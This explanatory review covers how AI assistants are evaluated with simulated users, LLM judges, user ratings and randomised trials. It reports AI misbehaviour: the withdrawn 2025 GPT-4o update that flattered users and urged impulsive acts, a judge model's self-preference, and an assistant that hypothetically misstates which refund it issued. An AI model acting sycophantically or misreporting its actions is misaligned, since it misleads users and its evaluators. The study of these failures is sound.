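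Seshadri and colleagues tried two smaller changes. When they told GPT-4o to use polite expressions sparingly, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. When they gave the simulator a name and home city from a particular country, the error fell by 7.9 points for India and rose by 8.6 for Kenya.

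These shifts may be largely noise. After the politeness change, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, and Seshadri and colleagues take this as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt. But if the assistant has an even chance of completing a task, repeating the five runs with the same prompt would move that task to another level about three times in four.

More capable models are not reliably better simulators either. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had an index of 74.7, well above the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro at 61.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2. OpenAI's models were an exception, as their scores generally rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1.

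Later models have not done much better. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, tested several on the index without Eval, because they lacked the human ratings for it. GPT-5.5 scored 76.7, Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.1 and Claude Opus 5 69.3. Without Eval, DeepSeek-V3.1's earlier score is 76.4, so the best general-purpose model had barely improved, although the two tests used different assistants. One likely reason is that developers train these models to be helpful and agreeable, which people with a complaint often are not. *OdysSim* (2026), by several of the researchers who built the index, also favours this training as the explanation.

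### Too little variety

A simulator could match the average customer and still represent customers poorly, because customers differ from one another. *The Average Patient* (2026) measures this in psychiatry, where simulated patients help train counsellors and test AI therapists. It mainly uses the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores each of nine symptoms of depression from 0 ("not at all") to 3. Two people with the same total score can have very different symptoms. One may sleep badly and have lost interest in things, while another feels worthless and cannot concentrate.

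The researchers asked each of 17 models to fill in the questionnaire repeatedly as a patient with a given severity of depression. They compared the answers with those of real respondents who had the same totals, using a US health survey of 41,714 adults. At totals from 15 to 24, between 47 and 62 percent of real respondents had all of the first eight symptoms to some degree, compared with at least 99 percent of each model's simulated patients. The answers of two real respondents differed 3.0 to 8.6 times as much as two sets of answers from the same model. Across nine sets of human data covering several conditions, people varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as the models.

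The paper explains this with an inequality from information theory. If Π is the description that the model receives and X₁, X₂ and so on are its answers, then

H(X) ≤ I(Π; X) + Σₖ H(Xₖ | Π).

H(X) measures the variety in whole answer sheets, in bits. I(Π; X) is the information the description carries into the answers, and the sum is the randomness left in individual answers once the description is fixed. A description that names one of four severities supplies at most two bits. The rest would have to come from randomness, but models tend to give the same answer to the same question. A set of 400 detailed client descriptions could supply up to 8.6 bits, enough for every client to answer differently. However, 43 to 68 percent of the answer patterns the models produced from them were distinct, compared with 97 to 98 percent among real respondents with the same totals.

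When simulated users vary too little, a test can hide a real difference between two assistants. When researchers gave simulated patients the symptoms of real survey respondents, an interviewing assistant correctly judged whether each of the first eight symptoms was present 96 to 98 percent of the time. An assistant that claimed every patient had every symptom would have scored 81 percent. But when simulated patients were told only how severe their condition was, they had almost every symptom, so the two assistants would have looked equally good.

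Using real symptom profiles also restored half to two thirds of the variety in those profiles. The refund shop could similarly build its simulated customers from actual complaints rather than one-line descriptions.

### Customers who don't leave

A simulated customer on τ-bench has a fixed goal and stops when it has nothing more to ask, whereas real customers can lose interest. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents seeking a match for their adult children through a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment.

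Chen sampled 374 conversations, about half of them with eventual buyers, and cut each one off at up to three points. At each point, a simulator playing the parent received the conversation so far and wrote the parent's next message. A language model then rated both this message and the parent's real one on a five-step scale, from resistance to a decision to buy.

For parents who never paid, the simulated messages were 0.40 steps closer to a purchase than the real ones, compared with 0.09 steps closer for parents who did pay. Among parents who never paid, resistance appeared in 25.1 percent of real messages and 13.5 percent of simulated ones. In one case, the parent wrote only "Busy", while the simulator produced a question about the price.

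Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or evasive. Its messages for non-buyers were now 0.10 steps too close to a purchase, and its messages for buyers were 0.19 steps too far from one. The gap between the two groups was almost unchanged, and Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other.

This conclusion is too strong. The simulator has no information about who will eventually pay, whereas a parent's real next message often contains a hint. Even a perfect simulator would therefore produce parents who seem too keen compared with eventual non-buyers and too reluctant compared with eventual buyers. The average over all customers is a fairer test. If we weight the two groups by their actual shares (28 percent of conversations led to a payment), the instruction reduced the average error from about 0.31 steps to 0.02, so a simple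 prompt seems to have corrected the overall level in this case.

Chen's results on sales tactics are more worrying because they don't depend on who paid later. After a sales pitch, 45.3 percent of real messages showed the parent considering a purchase, compared with 75.2 percent of messages from the simulator without the extra instruction. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5 and 4.7 percent. Because of this failure of effect fidelity, a developer who used the simulator to compare a pushy agent with one that asks more questions would greatly overestimate how much interest the pushy one creates.

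The study probably understates the problem of leaving, since Chen could compare messages only where the parent had sent one, and a customer who stops replying leaves no message to compare.

### The people were playing a role too

The participants in the two τ-bench studies had nothing to return. The researchers paid them to pursue a goal they had just read about, which could distort the comparison in either direction.

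Participants can misread or forget parts of an invented goal. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and judged the user alone to be at fault in 62.2 percent of the human failures and 40.0 percent of the simulated ones. Real customers are often unclear too, but they seldom forget what they came for. Some of the gap between 63.6 and 77.8 percent may therefore come from the role-play, and the assistant might do better with real customers than with participants.

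The participants in Zhou and colleagues' study had no money at stake and little reason to get angry or give up. Chen argues that any study with assigned goals will miss these reactions, because participants never have to decide whether the purchase or refund is worth the trouble. The study's human data may therefore contain less frustration than real help desk conversations do.

Role-play alone does not seem to explain why simulated patients are so uniform. *The Average Patient* includes data from a study in which researchers asked 39 uninjured students to fake the after-effects of an injury for money. These students answered "not at all" 90% as often as genuinely injured students with the same total scores. The 17 models playing an injured student did so at most 37% as often. The human groups were small, but the students who were pretending still resembled real patients far more than the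 models did.

Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to screen their participants, keeping only conversations that it rated as having faithful role-play and authentic-looking survey answers. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that one of the researchers considered good. If it tended to reject unusual people, the remaining participants would look more alike than real customers do. The participants were also all in the United States, and 89 percent spoke mainly English.

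People in each study talked to only one assistant, so neither study can show whether simulated users respond to a change of assistant as people do. This is the most important limit for release decisions. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their test with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant and found that the ranking of five simulators changed little, but no people talked to Gemini.

### Simulators built from real behaviour

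Several groups have tried to build better simulators from records of real users. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) bases its simulated users on 7,275 profiles drawn from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Chen notes its findings that baseline simulators matched real users' style only 6 to 8 percent of the time and that identical instructions about behaviour had very different effects on different models. Both findings favour using real users' records over hand-written instructions.

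*RealUserSim* also provides a test that compares whole simulated conversations with real ones. When Phan and colleagues ran it, GPT-5.5 matched the user's personality and mood in 99.3 percent of cases but the pacing of the conversation in only 49.6 percent. Models seem to be much better at copying a user's personality and mood than at spreading requests over a conversation as that user would.

Fine-tuning has also improved since Zhou and colleagues tested their four specialised models. *OdysSim* introduced OSim-8B, a small model trained to simulate human behaviour. Phan and colleagues trained MIMESIS-9B on 21 million examples from human conversations, then trained it further on 13 difficult behaviours, such as adding requirements late. On the version of the index without Eval, the two models scored 80.4 and 80.2, compared with 76.7 for GPT-5.5 and 91.8 for people. Both came close to people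 in their reactions to errors, and MIMESIS-9B had a calibration error of only 0.069. Both still scored far below people on communication style, at 62.1 and 51.8 compared with 87.4.

The calibration result needs some caution because Phan and colleagues seem to have reused an older figure. They report that their assistant, GPT-5.5, succeeded with 63.6 percent of real users, exactly the rate Zhou and colleagues found for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 succeeded with 82 to 84 percent of customers played by leading general models, and some of that difference may be because GPT-5.5 is a better assistant than GPT-5.2. If so, a simulator that lowers GPT-5.5's success rate to 63.6 percent could be harder to serve than real people.

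Simulated users can also score high on similarity despite serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users who were asking assistants to build apps and documents. For example, they told some simulated users to approve broken work and others to favour one assistant. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index, which a different team built, detected none of the faults, and three other published sets of measures detected five or six each. All four missed the favouritism, which directly biases comparisons between assistants.

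Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose their own measures, which detected all ten faults, but they had also chosen the faults. Even with these measures, ending conversations too early raised some similarity scores, because the unaltered simulator's conversations were longer than real people's and the fault offset this error.

A more direct way to test effect fidelity is to have people use two different assistants. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), from Google, collected more than 4,000 conversations in which paid participants shopped for clothes with either a good or a bad recommendation assistant and reported how satisfied they were. This let the researchers check whether simulators reacted realistically to an assistant whose behaviour was new to them. Simulators built from the human data adapted more realistically than one that had only a prompt, even though the prompt told it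 to quit if it became too annoyed. All of the simulators still differed from people. The difference between a good and a bad assistant is also much larger than the difference between two candidate versions of a refund assistant, so a simulator could pass this test and still respond wrongly to the changes a shop makes.

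## What is scored: automatic rewards, ratings and later benefit

Even if the refund shop's simulated customers behaved exactly like its real ones, the shop would still have to decide what to count as success. For the customer with the cracked kettle, it could record at least five things.

| Endpoint | What the shop records | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic reward | The database shows the refund in the answer key | The refund went to a closed card |
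| A model's rating | A language model reads the transcript and calls the claim resolved | The payment failed after the conversation |
| The user's own rating | The customer gives four stars as the chat ends | She believed a promise that was false |
| The completed task | The money is in an account she can use | She needed a kettle by the weekend |
| Later benefit | A month later she has a working kettle and has not had to write again | Very little, but the assistant is only one of the causes |

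The rows run roughly from the furthest from the customer's goal to the nearest. The order isn't strict, because a program that reads the database can establish that a refund exists, while a customer who rates the chat often knows only what the assistant said. The later endpoints are also harder to measure. The shop has to wait for them, and many customers won't answer a message sent a month later. Whether someone has a working kettle also depends on the courier and the manufacturer, and this extra variation means the shop needs more customers to detect the same effect. Developers therefore have good reason to use the earlier endpoints, but each is a surrogate for the later ones.

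### When the rule and the customer disagree

Zhou and colleagues had participants play the customer in the τ-bench tasks and compared the automatic reward with the participants' own ratings. After each conversation, the participant chose one of five answers about whether the assistant had completed the task. Participants judged the task a success in 70.6 percent of the conversations with a reward of 0, and judged it unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 percent of the conversations with a full reward.

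The assistant earned the reward in 63.6 percent of the 495 conversations, so these figures mean that participants reported success in about 127 of the 180 conversations with no reward and did not report it in about 104 of the 315 with a full reward. The reward therefore did not match the participant's report in nearly half of the conversations, and participants reported success about as often without the reward as with it. Their ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall performance were almost the same in the two groups. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the reward is "orthogonal" to quality as people perceive it.

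That claim is slightly too strong, because the reward was weakly associated with participants' answers. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.168. With 495 conversations, this is unlikely to be due to chance. Refusals probably account for part of the association. When participants said that policy had ruled out their request and the assistant had explained this clearly, 81 percent of conversations earned the full reward.

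Some of the 33 percent may be refusals of this kind, where the participant got no refund but the reward was still right. A customer who receives a refund she isn't entitled to will probably call the conversation a success, but a reward of 0 is more accurate. If a shop scored its assistant only by customers' ratings, it would therefore penalise honest refusals and favour a version that broke the policy to please people.

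Customers can also be unaware of what the assistant did. If it says that it refunded their card but issued store credit instead, they may leave satisfied and discover the mistake a week later. Participants in the study could see traces of the assistant's tool calls beside the chat, but they had little reason to check them because they had no money at stake.

In other cases the rule wrongly withholds the reward, either because the answer key has an error or because the assistant settled the claim in a different way that both the customer and the shop would accept. The percentages don't show how many of the 127 unrewarded successes each explanation covers. Finding out would take a reviewer who knows the policy and can see both the database and the transcript.

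The refund shop could avoid some of this confusion by recording separately whether the policy allowed the request, whether the assistant acted correctly, and whether the customer got what she wanted. With a single score of 0 or 1, a proper refusal and a completed refund both get a 1.

A language model that rates the conversation can make such distinctions, but its ratings also have errors. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questionnaire as the participants, about the same conversations. Its average rating was 1.11 points higher than theirs for human-likeness (on a scale with a two-point range) and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use the assistant again (a four-point range). It also rated overall performance higher, by 18 percent of the scale, but rated task completion slightly lower, by 0.15 points.

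A customer seeking a refund may not care whether the assistant seems human, so the largest of these errors is probably the least important. An error of the same size on both versions would also cancel out when the two are compared.

### A judge that errs differently on two versions

A judge may not be equally accurate on both versions, however, and Schultzberg works out what happens then. Call the share of good replies that the judge passes its sensitivity, Se, and the share of bad replies that it fails its specificity, Sp. If a proportion p of a version's replies are really good, the judge passes

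Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

of them. The first term is the good replies it recognises, and the second is the bad ones it lets through.

In Schultzberg's example, the new version raises the true success rate by 2.0 points, from 63 to 65 percent. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. If it is equally accurate on both versions, the pass rates are

old: 0.90 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 0.37 = 0.5855

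new: 0.90 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.6025.

The measured gain is 1.7 points. A judge like this shrinks every effect by 15 percent but never reverses its direction. If the judge stays the same from one change to the next, it doesn't alter the trial-level R² either.

Now suppose that the judge recognises only 87 percent of the new version's good replies, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. The new version's pass rate becomes

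0.87 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.5830,

and the true gain of 2.0 points appears as a loss of 0.25 points. A difference of three points in sensitivity is enough to reverse the result, and someone who checked the judge on a mixed sample of replies could easily overlook it.

Running more test conversations makes this worse, because it reduces the random error around the judge's average verdict without correcting the average, which is wrong here. With 1,000 independent conversations for each version, chance variation is much larger than a quarter of a point, so the wrong version scores higher about 55 percent of the time. With 100,000 each, the wrong version scores higher about 87 percent of the time, and with a million it almost certainly will.

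This kind of error is most likely when a change affects how the assistant writes. Schultzberg mentions self-preference, the documented tendency of language models to favour their own writing. If the shop replaced its assistant's model with the one that also acts as judge, the new version might gain several points for its style alone. Rewording the instructions might cause no such bias. The shop's record of past changes would then mix biased and unbiased effects, which could distort the relation between the score and real outcomes.

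Automatic rewards can have the same fault. A version that rounds to the nearest dollar would fail τ-bench's check for exact amounts, even when a customer would find the conversation clear.

Schultzberg's remedy is to have people label samples of both versions' replies and to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each version. To measure a three-point difference in sensitivity with a standard error of one point, the shop would need about 2,000 good replies from each version, which means labelling a little over 3,000 replies from each. The shop could use those same labels to estimate the gain directly, without the judge, with a standard error of about 1.2 points.

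A shop with fewer labels may only be able to bound how much the judge's accuracy differs between versions. If sensitivity and specificity each differ by at most three points, a measured loss of 0.25 points is compatible with any true effect from −3.8 to +3.2 points, so the shop would learn almost nothing about which version is better.

### Approval and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Using ratings from real users removes the model judge, but their approval is still a surrogate for benefit. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of helping them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

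The update had generally looked good in offline tests, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. It had also looked good in an A/B test, a randomised comparison in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of real users and recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies, and how much they used the product.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It adds that users preferred this version's replies to those of the other candidates and were more likely to come back to it daily.

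A small group of expert testers at OpenAI warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and were mostly concerned about its tone. None of the tests that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. The company chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later described this as "the wrong call".

OpenAI had also used approval to train the model, as one of the update's changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The A/B test then measured approval again, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well. Useful answers usually earn good ratings, but flattery can raise ratings without making the answers more useful, much as torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol without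 protecting the heart.

An A/B test also compares a new version only with the one already in use. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version that OpenAI restored was also too sycophantic, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. Even a good test of sycophancy would have shown no difference between a new version and an equally sycophantic predecessor.

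We can't tell from this episode how much harm the update did, because OpenAI did not follow the two groups in its A/B test to see how their lives went. Much of the pressure to withdraw it came from vocal users, who may not have been typical. But OpenAI's account does show that measuring real users' approval in a randomised experiment failed to reveal behaviour that the company's own guidelines discouraged. In its first statement, which the programmer Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

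*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provides more controlled evidence from two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Participants rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were more willing to use it again. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, they were also more likely to think they were in the right and less likely to say they should apologise or change their behaviour.

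This resembles the surrogate paradox. The main doubt is whether people's judgement got worse, because some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and the experiments recorded what people said they would do, which may differ from what they did. Even so, a developer who saw only the ratings would have chosen the sycophantic model without knowing about its effect on people's judgement.

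Frequent use is also an unreliable measure of benefit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or troubled people may have turned to it more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused those outcomes. But a rise in daily use could mean that users are doing either better or worse.

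OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. Testing for a known fault is sensible, but a sycophancy test would not detect the next way a model wins approval without helping. That is why the judgement of the testers who noticed something odd was worth more than it seemed at the time.

### What developers believed and what they logged

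People can also be wrong about whether a tool helped them with an ordinary task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI tools. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

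In the trial, tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to cut task time by 24 percent, and after the study they still believed AI had cut it by 20 percent. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39 percent reduction and machine-learning researchers predicted 38 percent.

The developers who gave the mistaken estimate also reported the measured times, by logging how long they spent on each task. The researchers also had screen recordings and examined 143 hours of them in detail. Logging a task only requires remembering how long it took, but estimating how much time AI saved also requires imagining the same task done without it, and none of the developers did the same task both ways.

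If the refund shop asks customers whether the new assistant saved them time, they have to compare it with a version they never saw. It would be better to randomly assign customers to the two versions, ask each how long the claim took, and compare the averages. Randomisation doesn't make the answers accurate, because a friendly assistant could still make a long conversation feel short. The error would then differ between versions, as the judge's did.

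The slowdown is out of date. METR (2025) explains that it thought from the start that the result might not hold elsewhere, and that it considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust lesson. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which METR began in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. For the returning developers, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the new ones, the estimate was 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

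These estimates are probably too low. Many developers declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks AI might have helped most. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much.

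A newer design doesn't require anyone to work without AI. METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave all participants eight hours to make the same program run faster and randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot resembles a release decision much more closely than the earlier trials did, because it compares two models used by real people and scores the finished work. But it covers only one task, which METR chose because a computer can measure the result.

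### From a completed task to a later benefit

Completing tasks faster doesn't necessarily produce a proportionate benefit. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had affected their work. The median answer was that it made them three times as fast, but their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week, although her project hardly needs one. Both figures are self-reported, so the 2025 trial gives reason to doubt their size.

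Records of actual work show a similar pattern. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully translate into more software. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, where colleagues check each change before accepting it. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The firms chose when to adopt the tools, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but the slower reviews plausibly explain why output did not keep up with coding productivity.

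The refund assistant could create a similar bottleneck. If the new version settles more claims per hour but gets more of them wrong, the number of settled claims will rise, but the shop's staff will spend more time reversing refunds and customers with difficult claims will wait longer for help. Counting only claims that stay settled for seven days, as Schultzberg's example does, would expose many of these mistakes. But customers who have given up don't write again either, so the shop would have to contact some of the customers it hasn't heard from and ask whether they got their money.

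## Whether simulated results predicted results with people

A few studies have run the same test with simulated users and with people. Depending on the study, they tried to predict how people would do on a particular task, which of several assistants people would prefer, or how people's behaviour would change when the assistant's did. Simulated users have done best at ranking assistants that differ a lot, but a shop deciding whether to release a rewritten refund assistant needs to know how customers will respond to a much smaller change.

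### Patients asking for medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever source they would normally use at home.

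Models given the full scenarios directly named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases, but people who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. The control group, most of whom used a search engine or went straight to a health website, did so in 47 percent, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. People with a model did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action.

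The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o. They told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, consult one of the three models, and answer the same questions. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time. This drop from 94.9 percent was a little over half as large as the drop with people.

The simulated patients' 60.7 percent was still too optimistic. A developer who compared it with the control group's 47 percent would have concluded that the models help, when they actually made people worse at identifying what was wrong. A fairer simulated trial would include a control group of simulated patients without a chatbot, but it is hard to see how to build one from GPT-4o, which names a relevant condition 94.7 percent of the time on its own.

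Transcripts of the human conversations suggest that the simulation missed how often people omit information and how poorly they judge a model's suggestions. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of all conversations, but people named one in their final answers only about half as often. A model typically suggested about two conditions, and 34 percent of its suggestions were relevant. People's final answers were barely more accurate, at 39 percent, so people were poor at telling good suggestions from bad. GPT-4o can probably tell them apart even when told that it has no medical knowledge.

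Simulated patients who score too high on average can still be useful if they struggle with the same scenarios as people. To check whether they do, Bean and colleagues plotted people's accuracy on each scenario against the simulated patients' accuracy and fitted a line for each model. The slopes are listed below with 95 percent intervals.

| Model consulted | Course of action | Relevant conditions |
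|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

With a slope of 1, people would do 10 points better, on average, on a scenario where simulated patients did 10 points better. With a slope of 0.33, people would do only 3.3 points better. With a slope of zero, the simulated results would not help predict which scenarios people will find hard, and a developer could do as well by guessing the same human accuracy for all ten. The intervals are wide because each line is based on only ten scenarios, but none comes close to 1.

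The slopes for the course of action may make the simulation look worse than it was. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, the simulated patients chose correctly in all ten runs or in none, so their scores were spread over the whole range from 0 to 100 percent. If people's scores were less than half as spread out, even a perfect correlation would give a slope below 0.5. The simulated scores may have partly reflected which scenarios were hard, while greatly exaggerating the differences. But a difference in spread can't explain the slope of zero for relevant conditions, where the simulation clearly failed.

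The researchers collected their data in 2024, using three models from that year. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it unclear whether users would benefit. A model that asked better questions might recover much of what patients leave out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) examines whether newer models ask key questions first, but its main evidence about patients' own use still comes from Bean and colleagues. Nobody seems to have used current models to repeat the full comparison between people, simulated patients and a control group.

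Simulated patients can reveal a chatbot's faults even when they don't predict how often people will succeed with it. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests of medical triage chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India, using simulated patients based on real conversations from each service. If a chatbot tells a simulated patient with an emergency to wait, its developers have found a fault to fix. The paper concludes that such tests reduce how many failures reach real users, but live monitoring is still necessary, partly because real conversations are longer and more varied.

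### Ranking four models with simulated twins

A developer choosing between assistants may not need to know how well each will do, only which is better. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested this with 530 people from 52 countries who had rated language models for an earlier study two years before. The participants returned to compare four models:

- a standard version of Llama 3.1
- the same model after further training on everyone's earlier ratings
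- a version whose training also adapted it to each participant
- a Llama model whose instructions described the participant

Each participant talked to all four models side by side without knowing which was which, then ranked them. They did this for four kinds of conversation, including one about their emotional wellbeing. People preferred both of the further-trained models to the standard one, and liked the model with a description in its instructions least.

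The researchers then built a simulated twin of each participant by giving GPT-4o the person's demographic details, values and stated wishes for how AI should behave. In one version, the twin held its own conversations with the four models and ranked them. In the other, it ranked the models after reading the participant's conversations with them.

Over the whole sample, the twins' rankings predicted the models' overall strength with people very well. The correlation between strengths estimated from the twins' rankings and those estimated from people's rankings was 0.98 when the twins held their own conversations and 0.99 when they read the participants' conversations.

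The twins were much worse at predicting what their own person thought. Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings by counting the pairs of models that both put in the same order (C) and the pairs they put in opposite orders (D). With four models there are six pairs, so

τ = (C − D) / 6.

A τ of 1 means complete agreement, and random rankings average 0. As a benchmark, Kirk and colleagues compared each person's ranking with the order implied by the scores that person had just given.

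| Compared with the person's ranking | Average τ | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Twin that held its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Twin that read the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| The person's own scores | 0.57 | 68.8% |

A twin with its own conversations agreed with its person on only about 56 percent of pairs, when guessing would give 50. Twins can still get the overall order of the models right, because errors about individuals largely cancel over 1,855 sets of rankings. If twins even slightly favour the models that people prefer, the overall order will be right.

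This lean could arise without any understanding of the participants. In the first reply, the model with a description in its instructions wrote an average of 262 characters, the standard model 306, and the two further-trained models 355. People and twins both preferred longer replies, to about the same degree. A rule that favoured longer replies would therefore have put the four models in nearly the right order, failing only to separate the top two.

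Those two were also the only models that people found hard to tell apart. Participants scored the personally adapted model 1.5 points out of 100 higher than the one trained on everyone's ratings. The twins that held their own conversations ranked the two models in the same order as people did, but the twins that read the participants' conversations reversed the order.

The good overall result also depended on the researchers shuffling the models' positions, which cancelled out a bias in the twins' rankings. Twins that held their own conversations ranked the first model best 44.9 percent of the time and the last model best only 7.2 percent of the time. People showed only a slight preference, for the last position. If a developer always listed the new version first, it would probably win regardless of its quality.

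Even when twins and people agree, the twins' rankings are evidence only of what people approve of, which may not be what benefits them. The further training made the models more sycophantic, by half a point on a scale from 1 to 10, and more inclined to act like a friend. People gave higher scores to more sycophantic conversations, and sycophancy also helped a model win first place with the twins. An accurate simulation of people's preferences would therefore lead a developer to choose the more sycophantic model, just as an experiment with real people would.

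The twins would also mislead a developer who wanted to know whether long conversations drift towards mutual flattery. When a real participant became more sycophantic, the model tended to become more sycophantic in its next reply, and the participant then did the same. When a twin became more sycophantic, the model tended to become less so. These are associations between successive messages, since nobody controlled how sycophantic each side was.

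Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o with a written profile is a fairly simple simulator by 2026 standards. A better one might predict individuals more accurately.

### Tutors and writing assistants

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared more assistants. In each of 909 conversations, one of 107 people worked with one of nine models on a mathematics problem or a document, then rated the interaction out of 10. GPT-4o played the users in matching simulated conversations and also did the rating.

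To compare the two sets of ratings, the researchers averaged them within 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or type of document. They calculated Spearman's ρ, the correlation between the groups' rankings in the two sets. With a basic simulator, ρ was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. Adding a detailed profile of each user raised it to 0.77 and 0.70. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with more than five dollars for one with a person.

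These correlations are high enough to be useful for choosing between assistants, but two features of the study probably make the simulator look more accurate than it is. The first is that Dou and colleagues extracted the profiles from the same human conversations whose ratings they were trying to predict, and the profiles included how the person gave feedback and asked for clarification. If someone asked for clarification because the assistant explained things badly, their profile contains information about the assistant as well as the user. A developer testing a new version has no human conversations with that version from which to extract profiles.

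The range of assistants also affects ρ. In the document task, people gave similar ratings to all the models except two weak ones from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, which account for six of the 27 groups. If a simulator put those six at the bottom, as people did, and ordered the other 21 at random, ρ would still average about 0.52. Most of the basic simulator's 0.55 could therefore come from ranking two weak assistants last. When the researchers later used their best simulators to test 18 assistants on documents, Phi-3 Medium scored 5.57 for the interaction and the other 17 scored between 8.82 and 9.10.

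The study also shows how much of the error comes from simulating the users. When GPT-4o rated the real human conversations, its ratings correlated with people's own at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents. When the users were simulated too, the correlations fell to 0.77 and 0.70. For documents, most of the lost accuracy came from the simulated users, even though they were given profiles taken from the real users.

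### Small differences between versions

Zhou and colleagues concluded after their comparison on τ-bench that simulators remain valuable for broad comparisons between models. The refund shop has a different problem because its two versions use the same model and differ only in how many questions they ask.

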